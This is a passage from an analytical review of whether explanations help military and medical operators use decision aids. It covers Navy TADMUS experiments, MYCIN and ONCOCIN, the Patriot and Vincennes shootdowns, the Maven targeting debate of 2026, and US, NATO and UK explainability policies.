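In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information center, the room from which officers direct a ship in combat. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order between teams. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft, little time, and many tracked contacts whose intentions were unclear.

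| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, early and midway | More (p < .05) |
| Critical contacts identified, late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p < .05) |
| Warnings, and radar illumination of threat tracks | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer (p < .05) |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | No significant difference |

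Five independent experts had decided which contacts were critical. These contacts may have become obvious by the late stage of a scenario even without help, so the benefit was mainly in recognizing them earlier, which leaves more options open.

The result for warnings is harder to interpret. Some experts argued that a warning is provocative, and that a commander with a clear picture of the situation might reasonably hold off on issuing one. This is plausible, so the number of warnings cannot show whether the teams' judgement improved.

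These are good results from real operators but weak evidence about the effect of explanation. The prototype also presented altitude, speed and weapon ranges more clearly than the Navy's existing displays, and it reminded officers of pending actions. Any of these features could have produced the gains. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test the displays separately.

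The reported evidence on Basis for Assessment comes from observation and ratings. Observers noted once a minute whether the officers were attending to the prototype, and the officers were doing so in 66 percent of the samples. They looked most often at the upper half of the screen, which held the track data, the history of the track's movements and the Response Manager. Basis for Assessment was in the lower half. Officers rated it as a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time to use it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

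Morrison and colleagues go further and write that the display makes such attacks less likely, but they do not report how many mistaken engagements occurred with and without it. They also expect explanation displays to be particularly useful to less experienced officers, but they tested only experts.

The published ratings cover usefulness (5.97 out of 7 overall) and ease of use (4.16 out of 5), but the experiment did not measure trust. The paper does not report how often the aid's threat ratings were wrong, so it is unclear whether officers caught its errors. Several officers asked for a way to override the aid's priorities and threat ratings, which suggests that they sometimes disagreed with them.

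Officers' views on explanations had differed before the test. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, interviewed experienced officers about seven proposed displays. One display, SABER, showed hypotheses about an aircraft's intentions with the evidence and assumptions behind them, much as Basis for Assessment later did. Rummel sorted the officers into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users". One officer's preferred screen omitted SABER. Hoffman and colleagues found similarly varied needs among professionals who worked with AI.

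### Basis for Assessment and the officers' own reasoning

Experienced Navy personnel criticised the algorithm behind Basis for Assessment as too simple. A complete and faithful list of reasons does not help much if the reasoning is poor, so researchers went back to study how officers judge threats. Liebhaber and Feher summarise the results in *Air Threat Assessment*.

The officers drew on 18 cues in all, but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were the aircraft's origin, its transponder signals, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an air route, and its radar emissions. Track 17's aid uses two of these six. The aid's other conditions, heading and range, were among the less important cues.

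Officers began with a guess about the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and compared the cues with what that type should do. When a cue did not fit, they kept the original guess, and in about 36 percent of such cases they offered an explanation for it. This resembles the explanation effect in the auditing experiments, where thinking up an innocent cause made that cause more believable.

Liebhaber and colleagues turned these findings into a rule-based algorithm:

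1. It selects the cues and expected values for the presumed type of aircraft, along with a starting threat rating.
2. It checks the six most important cues, and adjusts the rating for each. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8, on a scale from 1 to 7.
3. If all six are as expected, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it goes on to the less important cues until the aircraft fits the expected type again or no cues are left.

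The researchers compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708 (p = .022), so the two sets of ratings shared about half of their variation. Together, these figures imply a small sample of about ten aircraft. Agreement with officers also does not establish that the algorithm is accurate. An algorithm that copies their judgement may copy their habit of sticking with a first guess, and officers would probably find its reasons convincing because those reasons resemble their own.

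Liebhaber and Feher then proposed a new version of the display that would list every cue the algorithm uses, in order of importance. Cues that raised the threat rating would have a bar on one side, and cues that lowered it would have a bar on the other. They insist that the display must show the same cues that produce the rating, so that the explanation is faithful to the algorithm. The overall rating would appear only as high, medium or low, because officers thought a number would suggest too much precision.

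The bars would show an officer how much each fact counts, which a trace of Track 17's rules cannot do. They might show, for example, that a track's high rating came almost entirely from one intelligence report. But the published test covers the algorithm, not the display. Liebhaber and Feher write that a usability study was still needed, and it is still unknown whether the lists and bars help officers catch a wrong rating.

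### Suggested actions change orders without changing beliefs

An aid can influence officers without giving them any reasons. In St. John (1998), *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, 16 Navy officers looked at printed snapshots of eight air-defence situations, five with aircraft that were probably commercial and three with aircraft that were probably hostile. Each snapshot included a version of the Response Manager, and the officers had 15 seconds to give an order. They also rated the aircraft's threat from 1 to 7.

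The researchers varied the list of suggested actions. A general list ran from monitoring and defensive measures to preparations for an attack. A specific list showed only the actions suited to the presumed type of aircraft. For commercial aircraft, these were the five mildest. A combined version showed the general list with the suitable actions marked in colour. The instructions made clear that the actions were only suggestions.

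For the commercial aircraft, the list significantly affected how aggressive the officers' orders were (p = .0001), and their orders tended to match the listed actions. For the hostile aircraft, the list made no significant difference, although an earlier experiment had found an effect for both types. Officers who saw different lists rated the aircraft as equally threatening but chose different responses. St. John concludes that the list worked as a memory aid that directed attention to certain actions.

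Half of the officers had served as commanding officers or tactical action officers, and the lists influenced them as much as they influenced the other officers. The aid gave no justification for its suggestions, and the officers had little time to think of one in 15 seconds. This is evidence against the idea that experts will disregard a machine's suggestions unless it justifies them.

The experiment used paper snapshots and did not test whether officers would follow an unsuitable suggestion. The specific list for commercial aircraft also contained only actions that scored zero for aggression, so following it guaranteed the lowest score. Even so, a questionnaire about the threat would have missed the entire effect. A questionnaire could also miss the effect of an explanation that names a response, because an officer may act on the explanation without becoming more convinced that the aircraft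 is hostile.

### Targeteers who solved the problem themselves

The Air Force specialists in Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, were under less time pressure. The study, sponsored by an Air Force laboratory, used eight targeteers, who choose targets for air strikes and had an average of 4.8 years' experience in targeting. Each had a two-hour session to work out why a simulated aid had ranked enemy airbases as it did.

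The aid was a notebook of printed pages, and it used a calculation instead of if-then rules. It divided the benefit of attacking a base by the cost. The instructions gave this example:

- The base has 10 aircraft of interest. Each can normally fly three sorties (missions) a day, but distance halves the rate, so the base can produce 10 × 3 × 0.5 = 15 sorties.
- Two attacks on revetments (protective walls around parked aircraft) each leave 90 percent of the base's capacity, and one on the runways leaves 85 percent. The base can then produce 15 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 10.3 sorties, which is a reduction of 4.7.
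- The attacks need 57 sorties by one type of aircraft or 28 by another. The aid's formula turns these into a cost of 43.
- The ratio is 4.7/43, or about 0.11, which is very low, so the aid would give the base a low priority.

All eight people received an account of these calculations and the experts' estimates behind them. Half also received a one-page, step-by-step summary of the aid's method. Separately, half saw maps and a data sheet for each base, which matched the way targeteers usually work, while the others saw large tables, which matched the way the aid worked. Each combination had two people.

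| Score, all four people in each group | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Factors behind the rankings correctly identified | 111 of 172 (65%) | 96 of 172 (56%) |
| Pairs of target components put in the aid's order | 130 of 220 (59%) | 107 of 220 (49%) |

In ordering the pairs, the group without the summary did no better than guessing, which would get about half of them right. The group with the summary did somewhat better, but the differences were not statistically significant. Individual scores for identifying factors ranged from 17 to 37 out of 43, and with so few people, a difference of this size could easily reflect who was in each group. Tolcott and colleagues call their results "only suggestive", but they state the benefit of the summary more firmly in their conclusions.

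Consulting the reasons more often did not noticeably help either. People with the large tables consulted the experts' estimates 153 times, compared with 46 times for those with maps. Of the four people who consulted the estimates most, two had the highest scores for identifying factors and two had the lowest.

The targeteers' behaviour was more informative than their scores. They usually chose targets by their own methods, compared these with the aid's list, and then asked about the differences. They often said that they did not understand why one target had such a high priority and that they would have picked another. Answering them required a contrastive explanation, which the notebook was badly suited to provide because its tables did not place two choices side by side. Tolcott and colleagues recommend displays that compare the user's choice with the aid's, first by overall score and then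 in increasing detail.

Some disagreements were about the goal. One targeteer thought that friendly forces should do as much damage as possible, whereas the aid counted only the reduction in enemy sorties relative to the cost. Others would have hit aircraft in the open immediately, even when the aid predicted that attacking something else would have a greater effect two or three days later. A list of the aid's calculations cannot resolve such a dispute, because users would need a justification of why its designers chose that measure.

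The aid also contained an unintended error. It gave a high priority to attacking unsheltered aircraft even when a base had only one or two, which the researchers considered unreasonable but noticed only after scoring the answers. Anyone who had sensibly ranked those aircraft lower had lost marks for not matching the aid's order. When the researchers left that component out, scores rose to 64 percent with the summary and 55 percent without it.

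The study therefore shows the difference between understanding an aid and judging its advice, but it measured only understanding. It did not record whether the targeteers would have accepted the plan or how much they trusted the aid. All of them agreed they would treat such a system's recommendations as one source of information among others. The result applies only partly to rule-based aids. Following a long calculation is harder than reading the three rules behind Track 17's warning, but users of either kind of aid are likely to compare its answer with their own.

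An earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk gave Tolcott and colleagues another reason to value a user's understanding of how an aid works. People solved problems together with an expert system, and the person and the system each had information the other lacked. Participants who had learned how the system reasoned did better, and they did better still when their own method differed from the system's. The participants were not experts in the task, but the result suggests that an aid need not use the same method as its user if the user understands it.

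### Explaining why an aid may be wrong

Most explanations in these experiments supported a particular rating or recommendation. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) instead tested an explanation of why an aid might make mistakes. University students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from a simulated detector.

The students initially expected the detector to be reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who were told why it might err trusted it more and relied on it more. The explanation raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted, so it could correct disuse of a reliable detector but also cause misuse of an unreliable one.

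The task had a military subject, but the participants were students. The result still bears directly on the claim that operators will not trust a system without an explanation. The students trusted the detector at the start, before they had any account of its errors, and lost that trust when they saw it fail. Explaining the errors then helped to preserve trust.

Users may also trust an aid more when it agrees with them. In a recent study of triage, the task of deciding which casualties to treat first, agreement raised the odds of trust by a factor of 1.87. Lack of an explanation was associated with lower trust (odds ratio 0.64), but the evidence for this was weak (p = .10). If half of all users would otherwise trust the aid, these ratios mean that about 65 percent would trust it when it agreed with them, and about 39 percent when it gave no explanation.

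An odds ratio of 0.64 for having no explanation means that having one goes with odds about 1.56 times as high, which is not far below 1.87. This estimate is less certain, and the true effect could be large or close to zero, so the p-value does not show that explanation hardly matters. The effect of agreement is also a concern, because an aid can correct a user's mistake only by disagreeing. The Air Force targeteers, who judged the aid against their own solutions, would have been most suspicious of it when it could have corrected them.

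### What the display shows now and what users learn for later

*Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) distinguishes the information an operator can see when making a decision from explanations that improve understanding over time. Under time pressure, operators depend on what the display shows at the time, and explanations mainly prepare them for later decisions.

The Navy's results fit this view fairly well. Officers in the TADMUS test spent most of their time on displays they could take in at a glance, found mostly textual displays harder to use, and valued Basis for Assessment when they had time for it. St. John's officers responded to a list of actions within 15 seconds. The targeteers, by contrast, struggled to follow an unfamiliar aid's reasoning in two hours, which suggests that an operator should learn the general method before an emergency.

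However, where officers looked does not show how much each display helped. A list of evidence that an officer consults once, before firing on an airliner, could help more than a speed reading that he checks fifty times. To measure the list's effect, researchers would have to give it to only some teams, include airliners that behave suspiciously, and count the mistakes, which the TADMUS evaluation did not do.

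Display and explanation also overlap. The Response Manager showed an action and the range that made it timely, so an officer could see the reason without asking. An aid could do the same for Track 17 by marking the four facts behind the warning on the radar picture, so that operators could see the trace as they decided. Training could cover longer material, such as why silence away from the air routes is suspicious and when that reasoning fails.

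*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the Navy's plan for an experiment in which teams would work through a scenario with its prototype aid, then replay it, pausing at critical moments to discuss their decisions. One such moment arises when an aircraft comes within missile range while still in its own country's airspace, and the rules of engagement forbid a warning until it leaves. Inexperienced officers often mishandled this situation, and a pause gave them time to plan for it.

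The plan was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the aid and several hours of training with eight that had neither, so any difference could have come from the aid, the training or the two together. Five other teams had used the aid without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure.

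## What systems in service and accident inquiries show

Cases from service can test whether explanation is necessary or sufficient for a decision aid to be used, because a hospital or navy decides whether to install the aid and its staff then decide whether to follow it. In an experiment, by contrast, participants use the aid because researchers give it to them.

### MYCIN and ONCOCIN

MYCIN could answer physicians' questions about its reasoning, yet it never entered routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by the team that built it, explains why. The program worked, and the team could have tried it in a clinic with little further effort. They decided against it because they expected physicians to reject it "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". The chapter names these obstacles:

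- **Physicians felt no need for it.** Most were satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics, even though data on antibiotic use had shown a need for such a system.
- **It was extra work.** A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held.
- **It was slow.** MYCIN shared a research computer, and when that machine was busy a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour.
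- **Its knowledge was incomplete.** The rules did not cover enough infections, two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money for adding rules was hard to find.

The team had also lost interest in putting MYCIN into service, since they now saw flaws in its design and preferred to address them in a new program. They stopped active research on MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made its rules badly outdated.

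A good explanation facility was therefore not enough to get MYCIN into service. Its designers predicted that physicians would reject the program, but physicians did not actually do so, and the case leaves open whether they would have trusted it.

MYCIN's designers chose backward chaining largely so that the program could ask short questions and would not have to understand free English. One drawback was that physicians could not volunteer an important fact before the program asked about it. Backward chaining also made the WHY command possible.

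For their next program, ONCOCIN, the team chose a task that suited the clinic, advising on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans. Most of the rules came from the written plans. Physicians already filled in a form at each visit, and the designers put that form on the screen.

| | MYCIN | ONCOCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the day's work | A separate consultation | Replaced a paper form |
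| Time at the terminal | Up to 30 minutes or an hour | 5 to 7 minutes |
| Order of data entry | Set by the program | Chosen by the physician, who could leave most items blank |
| Explanation | On request, through commands and typed questions | A brief justification of the selected drug dose, shown on the screen |
| Use in care | None in routine care | Limited use in one Stanford clinic from May 1981 |

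After ONCOCIN's release, physicians disliked being interrupted with extra questions and having to justify even a small change in dose that came from using a different size of pill. Their complaints had little to do with the program's own explanations. The team removed the interruptions and set ranges within which a physician could change a dose without giving a reason. Physicians found the program more attractive once it could print a progress note, which saved them from dictating one.

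Both programs explained their advice, so the presence of explanations cannot account for the difference in use. The cause is hard to identify because the team changed the medical subject, the users and most of the design at the same time. The form of explanation changed too, from answers on request to a line that was always visible. ONCOCIN's success was modest. At first it was available only three mornings a week, and it was still an exception to the clinic's routine when the team described it.

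### Aids that entered service with little explanation

Many hospitals have rule-based aids in their prescribing software. A typical rule displays a warning when a clinician orders a penicillin-family drug for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The warning usually names the drug and the allergy, which amounts to a trace of a one-step rule, but it seldom includes much justification or lets the clinician ask a question.

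Kensaku Kawamoto and colleagues examined 70 trials of clinical decision support for a 2005 review in the *BMJ*. Four features independently predicted whether a system improved clinical practice: it gave advice automatically as part of normal work, it did so at the time and place of the decision, it recommended an action rather than only assessing the patient, and it ran on a computer. Thirty of the 32 systems with all four features improved practice. Giving reasons was not one of the four. The trials differed in many other ways, so the review does not prove that reasons are useless, but its findings about timing and workflow fit the changes the Stanford team made for ONCOCIN.

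Hospitals have widely adopted drug safety alerts, but clinicians rely on them little. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts, depending on the study. Many of those overrides were probably right, because alerts often concern risks that do not matter for the patient. Longer explanations would not make those alerts relevant.

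The US military's Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped planners move troops and equipment to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. A deployment plan lists many units and cargoes with their dates and ports, and planners have to revise it whenever priorities change. DART let them edit the plan on a screen and simulate it to check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out. Its developers worked closely with the planners and delivered a prototype quickly. Officials at DARPA, which paid for it, later claimed that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on artificial intelligence.

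Accounts of DART attribute its acceptance to its speed and to this close work with planners. DART is weak evidence about rule-based aids because it was mainly a database editor joined to a simulation. Planners could also make sense of a result themselves, for example by changing the plan and rerunning the simulation when it showed that a shipment would arrive late.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

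Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. Its software classifies each track by criteria its designers programmed, and in this respect it resembles the invented aid for Track 17. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss, which happened as follows:

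1. The Tornado began its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. Its transponder for answering military identification signals had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew did not know about.
2. Patriot's computer compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The flight path fitted them, and the aircraft had not answered an identification signal.
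3. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight toward them. The system interrogated the track for identification and got no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, in accordance with their rules of engagement.

The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. In the terms of Track 17, the engine correctly applied a bad rule.

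According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's display shows the computer's conclusions as icons. The British summary also mentions a symbol, but no list of the criteria that the track had met. Crews still acted on the classification. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces this trust back further. Hawley worked for the Army Research Laboratory, which studied the losses at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who was worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation". A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army had not included this in training or operating procedures. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.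 Hawley warns against blaming them too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Patriot case is strong evidence against the claim that operators will not trust a system without an explanation. It isn't a perfect test, because nobody surveyed the crews about their trust before the losses, and soldiers under orders may follow a system they doubt. But the officials who examined Patriot worried that crews trusted it too much, and they attributed this to training, the Army's habits and the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

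The crew had one minute, which was more than enough time to read a short trace such as "Anti-radiation missile, because it is descending toward this battery at this speed and has not answered identification signals." But they already knew two of those reasons, since the symbol showed a missile coming toward them and they had seen that the track did not reply. The trace would have helped mainly a crew member who knew how broad the criteria were and could think of a returning aircraft that would also meet them.

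Two other pieces of information would probably have been more useful. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted identification code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1, but the battery had never loaded the Mode 1 codes. "No reply to Mode 4; Mode 1 not available" would have shown the crew that the missing reply was weaker evidence than it looked, though a complete power failure in the Tornado's transponder might have silenced both modes. A display could also have warned that the classification might soon change. It depended on a descent that had only just begun, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A crew that believed a missile was coming would still have had to accept the risk of waiting.

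The crew also could not easily check anything, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. If an explanation had raised a doubt, they would have had less than a minute to resolve it over that link.

The figures for the whole campaign show how a rare error can make up a large share of a system's decisions to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. US batteries mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. But they fired on only 11 targets in all, so these two made up 18 percent of their engagements. By Hawley's count, the other nine targets were all ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only target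 that US crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

A crew that knew these proportions would have had reason to doubt the symbol before reading any trace. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley's group recommended reconsidering the operator's role and training crews to a higher level of expertise.

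### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner and supplied data, but the crew themselves wrongly concluded that it was a hostile fighter. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew reported with the data the system recorded.

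| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb after take-off | A descent toward the ship |
| Speed | Normal for an airliner | Increasing as it approached |
| Transponder | A civil code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

Fogarty's investigators thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and an operator had apparently left his identification equipment aimed there after the airliner had moved on. The investigators concluded that stress, concentration on one task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted later information to fit that expectation.

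Some later analysts have offered another possible explanation for the reported descent. The ship first gave the airliner one track number and then adopted another. They argue that the old number was reassigned to a distant military aircraft that was descending, and that someone who asked for data under the old number got data on the wrong aircraft. If they are right, the way the system assigned numbers caused part of the mistake, and the crew's expectations explain less of it.

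The display also made the climb easy to miss. The large screens in front of the captain showed a track's position, course and speed but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a smaller display, and an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether it was rising or falling. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended studying ways to show climb or descent on the large screens.

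An explanation facility would have had nothing to explain, because the crew, not Aegis, had identified the aircraft as an F-14. A rule-based aid that rated threats might have helped if, like the Navy's later TADMUS display, it had shown the evidence against the crew's identification beside it, in this case "climbing" and "civil transponder code". According to Fogarty's report, the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat. He had time to read two facts, even during a surface battle, but probably not to question a long chain of rules.

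The aid's answer would still have depended on where its facts came from. If an operator had entered the military code by hand, the aid's trace would have shown "F-14 transponder code" as though it were certain. The captain would have needed to see that the code came from one operator and that the system's own recording of the airliner did not contain it.

### What accidents leave out

Boards of inquiry meet when something has gone wrong, so the inquiries into the two losses show the harm done by trusting the system but not the benefits. Patriot crews also fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. The crews' habit of reacting quickly and trusting the system may well have contributed to that result, but nobody reconstructed what they saw on their screens in the same detail.

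An accident with many causes also gives little information about any one of them. The British inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, from the classification criteria to the routes that aircraft followed. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. A working Mode 4 transponder would have prevented the classification, and a delay in firing would probably have prevented the loss. An explanation might plausibly have prevented the loss too, but the inquiry has no evidence either way. The Defense Science Board adds that there were often too few data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents in general.

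Accident inquiries also have no comparison group. Measuring the effect of an explanation would require other crews who faced the same track with the system's reasons on their screens. Investigators know how the event ended, so the decisive clue stands out to them more than it did to the crew. An inquiry can establish that people relied on a system without seeing its reasons, but it cannot estimate how often an explanation would have stopped them.

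### The Maven Smart System and the 2026 targeting debate

By 2026, attention had moved to aids that help commanders choose targets. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes companies offering aids that use machine learning to recognise objects in images, spot anomalies and suggest actions. Some of these aids now include large language models. They are not mainly rule-based, so an explanation facility may have no chain of rules to print.

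The best-known of these systems in American service is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents possible targets to planners and commanders. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the military has deployed it across the entire department. He praised it for bringing together work that people had done in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

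That praise resembles the accounts of ONCOCIN and DART, in which each aid gained users by saving them work. Little is public about how much Maven's users can see of the reasons for its suggestions, so its spread does not prove that they accept unexplained advice. Probasco and colleagues also report that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated, and that commanders receive imperfect models anyway. If so, armed forces have been willing to use aids that nobody had shown to be accurate, and a lack of explanations seems unlikely to have been what held such aids back.

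On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October. Most public information about AI's role comes from officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg News.

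The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that the school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and that the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

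Whether people relied too much on AI is in dispute. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command staff had depended too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, though that average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target.

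If the officials' account is right, an explanation that traced the target back to the database would have repeated the error by giving "Revolutionary Guard facility" as the reason. It would have been more useful to show when someone last confirmed the entry and that Maven had not checked it against recent images. A list of the checks the software had and had not made could have corrected staff who wrongly believed that it looked for stale intelligence. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which addresses the error directly without relying on a user to notice it in an explanation.

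The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up these concerns at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing covered military AI and human rights in general, and the witnesses gave opinions, not findings about the strikes in Iran. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports their testimony. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", she told the commission. An explanation could supply some of the missing information, but it would take time to read.

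Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. He pointed out that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output, and that reconstructing how a complex system reached a recommendation can be hard. A rule-based aid's reasoning is easier to reconstruct because investigators can read its stored trace.

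Investigators would first need to know that a decision aid had been used. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians. Hehir (2026) gives an example in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a commentary critical of AI weapons. When the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024 from strikes that reportedly involved AI, it replied that it could not determine whether its forces had used AI.

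## Official requirements for explanation and the date of adoption

Governments can require decision aids to be explainable whether or not operators ask for explanations. Such a requirement can determine when armed forces adopt an aid only if it covers that aid, demands something the aid's designers might fail to provide, and is hard to avoid.

### What defence policies require people to understand

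The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for artificial intelligence in February 2020. The principle that AI should be "traceable" comes closest to requiring explanation. It requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. Training and good documentation could provide that understanding without any explanation of why a decision aid classified a particular aircraft as suspect.

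The Department of Defense's policy on weapons with autonomous functions, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), incorporates these principles and adds more specific requirements. Designers must use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Because the wording is "explainable by" rather than "explainable to", people must be able to explain the technology, but the weapon does not have to explain itself. The relevant personnel could be engineers, which is compatible with Wood's view that explanations mainly serve those who build and repair a system.

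The directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", such as one that clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It also requires feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For Track 17, the line "Operator: send warning. System: continue tracking" would match the example without giving any reason for the warning.

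In 2021, NATO and its member states committed to six principles for AI, including "Explainability and Traceability". The text in Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and lists review methodologies, sources and procedures among the means. A well-documented review could therefore count toward the principle even if operators never saw an explanation.

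The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is more detailed. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. Project teams must also identify each group that deals with the system and work out how much that group needs to understand. The policy recommends but does not require that each group receive explanations suited to its needs.

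In the same policy, the ministry accepts that it may be difficult or impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It writes, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which makes testing critically important. The ministry thus holds that people can judge a system's risks and benefits from its tested performance. This is close to Lee and See's point that trust can rest on performance without knowledge of process.

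Two of the British recommendations would help an operator more directly than a general duty to explain. One is that training should help users learn a system's limits and adjust their trust to the conditions. The other is that where AI advises an operator, the project team should also identify other sources of the same information. For Track 17, that might be a second ship's receiver, which could reveal that the first ship's receiver had failed.

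The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy does not require explanation. The closest it comes is a project on deterrence that is supposed to produce "interpretable results". In the strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) instead tells senior leaders and commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Which aids the policies cover, and how binding they are

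Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. An aid that runs on its own console and recommends radio warnings would probably fall outside it. If designers built the same aid into a ship's missile system, it could become part of what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and the design requirements would then apply. This category includes weapons that identify or prioritise possible targets for an operator, provided the operator decides which to engage.

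The directive requires special approval for many autonomous weapons, but not for semi-autonomous ones. Three senior officials must approve formal development, and three must approve fielding. The officials who approve fielding first check that trained operators can readily understand the interface and that the use of AI is consistent with the department's principles. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment, which is the kind of work Patriot does. Operators of such systems have very little time to read explanations, but they may particularly need to understand in advance how the system classifies targets.

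The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It is also unclear how often weapons have undergone this review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have done so under the directive's 2012 version. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

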